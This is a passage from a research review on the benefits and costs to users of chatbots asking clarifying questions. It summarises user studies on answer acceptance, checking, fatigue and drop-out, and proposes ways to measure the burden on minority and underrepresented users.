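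Better questions account for only part of this improvement. The original model's answers based on the trained model's conversations beat its answers based on its own conversations in at most 57% of comparisons. The rest apparently came from learning to use the replies. When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on questions alone, it lost its ability to answer and its results got worse. The users were simulated, and GPT-4 both wrote the ideal answers and judged the results, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real people.

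Ignoring a reply probably harms flagged minority users most, because their replies are more likely to contradict the model's guess. In the worked example, asking a flagged user lowers the average loss from 4.76 to 2.62 if the chatbot follows her reply. If it asks but gives her the majority's itinerary anyway, the loss rises to 5.76, because she has spent effort answering without getting a better itinerary. Asking is therefore better than guessing only if the chatbot acts on replies at least 32% of the time.

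The models in the finance test gave correct answers less often than that after asking, but a wrong calculation differs from an ignored preference, and larger models would probably do better. Before letting a chatbot question flagged users, a developer can give it the same request with opposite replies to its question and check whether its answers change in the right way.

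## What clarifying questions cost the people who answer them

Answering a question takes the user time and effort, even when the chatbot makes good use of the reply. In the worked example, that time and effort counts as much as one wrong detail. In experiments with real people, most participants did not mind answering a few questions. In one experiment, though, people checked an answer less carefully when the assistant had asked them questions first.

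### Two questions before each answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people each make three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock, renting an apartment or planning a night in New York. Half got an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two questions.

Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a preference left to the participant. For example, the New York hotel room had to cost less than $360 including fees, but participants could prefer a quiet street or a central one. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts and followed the replies. When it didn't ask, it picked one of the two options at random.

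The researchers prepared the answers in advance. Each participant saw one sound answer and two that each broke a requirement. One faulty answer recommended a hotel on a quiet street for $339 plus a compulsory $45 fee, a total over the limit. For participants who answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it had not asked about.

| | No questions | Two questions |
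|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time then evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Perceived need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences are statistically significant, though some only barely. Participants also found the questions useful, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. The questions may have saved time overall, because participants who answered them spent about 46 seconds less on each answer afterwards, and choosing between two options twice probably takes less than that. Participants may have saved some of this time because they had already thought about the options, but they probably saved some of it by checking less.

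The questions mainly made participants more willing to accept any answer, without making them noticeably worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for sound answers and 13 for faulty ones. How much harm this does depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty. If only a tenth had been, the same increases would mean that people accepted about 14 more sound answers and one more faulty one per 100 answers. Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because answers that followed participants' choices suited them better.

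Participants were more likely to miss a fault when it was close to something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a fault there, compared with 43% of answers with a fault elsewhere. When they could request changes, they named the fault 23% of the time if it was close to something the assistant had asked about and 37% of the time if it was elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the reduced checking. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, or people may look less closely at a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. If the second is right, a chatbot that correctly guessed a preference without asking might reduce checking in the same way, so the effect would not be specific to questions.

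### Why less checking matters for a flagged user

When a user answers a question about one detail, the chatbot still has to guess the others. In the worked example, it gets most of them wrong after an atypical answer. A user who gives an atypical answer has the most reason to check the itinerary, but being asked the question may have made her less likely to check it.

The faults planted in the experiment broke requirements that participants could read on the screen. A flagged user's itinerary is more likely to conflict with a preference she never stated, and she may find that harder to notice. The experiment does not show how well people notice errors of this kind.

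Participants' requests for a different option because of personal taste give some indirect evidence on unstated preferences. They made such requests after 19% of answers when they had been asked no questions and after 11% when they had been asked two. The two questions reduced the number of randomly chosen options per answer from three to one. If people had objected to unsuitable options at the same rate as before, we would expect the requests to fall to about 6%. The actual figure was higher, so there is no sign that the questions made people overlook options they disliked. The comparison is rough because participants could also ask for something outside the two options.

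Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants show which parts of an answer follow from the user's replies and which rest on assumptions. For example, a chatbot could tell the traveller that it chose the hotel from her reply but guessed how much she wants to spend on meals. They warn that simply marking a topic as covered could make people check it even less. They also suggest that the system take more care checking the parts it asked about, since users are more likely to miss faults there. The experiment did not test either idea.

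### Whether people are willing to answer

People may tolerate more questions when the problem matters to them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 adults in the United States discussed a health question of their own with two assistants, in random order. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rarely asked for details in its first response. The other was a version the researchers had trained to ask for details such as recent infections or injuries.

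When participants compared the two assistants directly, they found the one that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which they would use for a future topic. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with the assistant that asked questions and 3.3 with the other. For some participants, the extra turns may have cancelled out the benefit of a better answer.

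The two assistants also had different layouts. The one that asked questions showed its best answer so far in a separate column, so participants never had to reply before seeing an answer. The researchers adopted this layout after testing an earlier version that put questions within or after long answers. In that test, only one of ten participants replied to the questions directly, and some didn't notice them or thought they were rhetorical.

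Some people don't mind waiting for an answer. In a preliminary study by Sayres and colleagues, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that spent four turns asking questions before it answered, rather than one that answered at once. All the participants had symptoms they wanted to understand, and one compared the experience to talking to a doctor. People may be less patient when they want a chatbot to plan a weekend away.

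Two studies at the University of Hawaii covered everyday writing tasks. In the pilot, reported in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, Tix and Binsted had eight people request a short document, such as an email, and answer three questions about it. Participants then rated two versions, one that used their answers and one that ignored them. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that they would answer questions if this led to better results was 4.69. But their answers hardly improved the document. Both versions scored 4.31 for quality, and the version that used the answers scored 3.77 for usefulness, compared with 3.69 for the other.

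The pilot is weak evidence about how annoying the questions were. A researcher watched every session, which may have made participants more polite. The paper also reports an average of 0.54 for agreement that the questions were annoying, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

In the full study in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), 65 participants worked without supervision. They preferred the version based on their replies for 41 documents and the other version for 25, with no preference for 5. In the final survey, 84% were willing to answer questions if the results improved, and 59% disagreed that the questions were annoying.

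These figures probably overstate how welcome the questions were, because only people who finished took the survey. Users abandoned the study after 14 of the 89 requests they entered, and Tix does not say why. If each of the 14 requests came from a different person who found the questions annoying, the share who disagreed that the questions were annoying would fall from 59% to about 48%. Willingness to answer also depended on getting a better result. A majority user whom the system flags by mistake may be less willing, because answering usually doesn't improve her result.

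For half of the documents, participants chose to request further changes to one or both versions. After those changes, they preferred the version based on their answers in 18 cases and the other in 13, a difference that was no longer significant. Correcting a document may therefore provide some of the same benefit as answering questions about it, although this comparison includes only people who chose to make corrections.

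### When questions become tiring

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people read about a product and then helped a search system find it by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to its questions. Each answer took them about 7 seconds on average. Many users would probably rather spend 7 seconds answering than get one wrong detail in an itinerary, so the worked example may overstate the burden of a short question. But this figure does not include the effort of typing a longer reply or the discomfort of disclosing something private.

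How tiring participants found the questions seems to have depended on whether answering them led to useful results. In one version of the experiment, the system used the correct answer to each question even if the participant answered wrongly. In the other, it used the participants' own answers.

| | System used the correct answers | System used participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
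| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Users with unusual preferences may have an experience closer to the one in the second column. If a system interprets their replies according to what most people mean, it will take longer to find what they want, and more of its questions will seem irrelevant.

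Participants gave wrong answers 12% to 17% of the time, even though they had just read a description of the product. Such mistakes also reduce the value of asking. If 15% of replies in the worked example were mistaken, the average loss from asking a flagged user one question would rise from 2.62 to 3.63. That is still lower than the 4.76 from guessing, but the benefit of asking would be about half as large.

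Irrelevant questions can annoy people even when answering is optional. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people use a web search engine that sometimes showed a question above the results. Someone looking for information about Bellevue, Washington, might see a good question about which Bellevue they meant, or a poor one about Bellevue Hospital in New York. People clicked an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones.

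Average satisfaction was 3.33 out of 5 both in searches without questions and in searches with several good questions, although people more often called the latter helpful. It was 3.04 when a good question followed a poor one, and 2.97 in searches with one poor question after another.

The comparison with searches without questions is not entirely fair. People entered about six queries in searches with questions and about two in searches without them, so the searches with questions may have been harder or less successful from the start. Still, a larger study had similar results. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good questions improved search performance and satisfaction, while poor and even mediocre ones did harm.

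A flagged user may find more questions irrelevant than other people do, as when someone who needs step-free routes gets a question about museums.

### Leaving, and losing interest over time

Some people leave rather than answer. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) describes a survey in which an AI asked follow-up questions. Asking people to elaborate on their first answer raised the drop-out rate by 2–3%, but later follow-up questions did not raise it further. People may have got used to the questions, or those who disliked them may already have left.

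This survey is also one of the few sources of evidence on how the burden varies between groups. The researchers found no difference between groups in how much the follow-up questions increased drop-out. But among people who had to elaborate, those aged 60 and over, those on mobile phones and those with a bachelor's degree found the survey less easy to use. A developer who looked only at drop-out could therefore miss a burden that falls more heavily on some users.

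None of these experiments followed people over many conversations. The nearest evidence comes from health programmes that send regular messages. In *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement with Digital Mental Health* (2025), the average daily response rate to automated messages fell from 93% in the first week to 47% in the eighth. Participants said the novelty had worn off and they were sometimes dissatisfied with the content or frequency of the messages. One called replying "a chore". Users of a sleep chatbot in *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025) also said their interest had faded, and some wanted to speak instead of typing.

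People may tire of clarifying questions more slowly than these results suggest. The mental health messages arrived every day whether or not people wanted help, whereas a chatbot asks a clarifying question only after the user has requested something. Interest in a new programme also tends to fade for other reasons. But the results show that a burden people accept in the first week may put them off by the eighth. A 17-minute experiment like Zheng and colleagues' can't detect that change.

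### How far the results reach

The people in these experiments probably found answering easier than many chatbot users would. Zheng and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to have English as their first language, at least 200 completed studies and an approval rate above 99%. The oldest was 48, and most used AI tools daily or weekly. People who regularly answer questions for money are unlikely to find two multiple-choice questions a burden.

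The other samples have similar gaps. Tix excluded people who were not fluent in English, and 82 of the 89 people in the web search study were native speakers. The health study was somewhat broader, since 15% of its participants had never used a chatbot, but its main results are averages over all participants. So we can learn little from these experiments about people who write in a second language, have difficulty reading or use a screen reader. Some of them may also be among the underrepresented users whose extra work raises the question of fairness.

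The experiments did not identify users with rare preferences. About 15 people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues agreed that the questions took extra effort, which is too few to show whether they had anything in common. Each question offered only two options, and someone with rare preferences may have wanted neither.

### Measuring the cost for different groups

To study how the burden of answering varies, researchers would need to recruit people who find it harder, for example through language schools and disability organisations as well as survey websites. They should record each person's first language, the device they use and any difficulty with reading. They should also measure each person's support rate, to separate minority users from underrepresented ones.

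Each participant would bring several real tasks. For each task, the researchers would randomly assign the chatbot to guess, ask a multiple-choice question or ask an open question. Participants could skip the question or leave. The researchers would compare each person's tasks with one another so that they wouldn't mistake slow reading for a delay caused by the questions.

The researchers would record how long people took to read and answer, how much effort it took and whether they minded disclosing the information. They would also measure how carefully people checked the results, which they could do by collecting each person's preferences some weeks earlier and planting errors that conflict with them. Some participants should continue for several months to show whether the burden grows.

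Detecting a difference in burden between two groups would take far fewer participants with effort ratings than with drop-out rates. Ratings in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about 175 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 points. Suppose that 10% of people drop out when they aren't asked a question, and that a question raises this by 3 percentage points in one group and 6 in the other. If each person got either a question or no question, detecting that difference would take about 15,000 people in total. The lack of a difference in drop-out between groups in the AI-assisted survey is therefore weak evidence that the burden was equal.

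To use the results in a rule for asking, the researchers would also have to measure the burden in the same units as the benefit. They could offer participants a choice between answering a question and accepting a plan with one, two or three wrong details. The number at which people switch to answering would show how many wrong details they consider as bad as a question. In the worked example, asking a flagged user is better than guessing unless she finds the question worse than about 3.1 wrong details. If the minority makes up 2% of users, the limit falls to about 0.5, so a modest difference in burden between groups could change whether the chatbot should ask.
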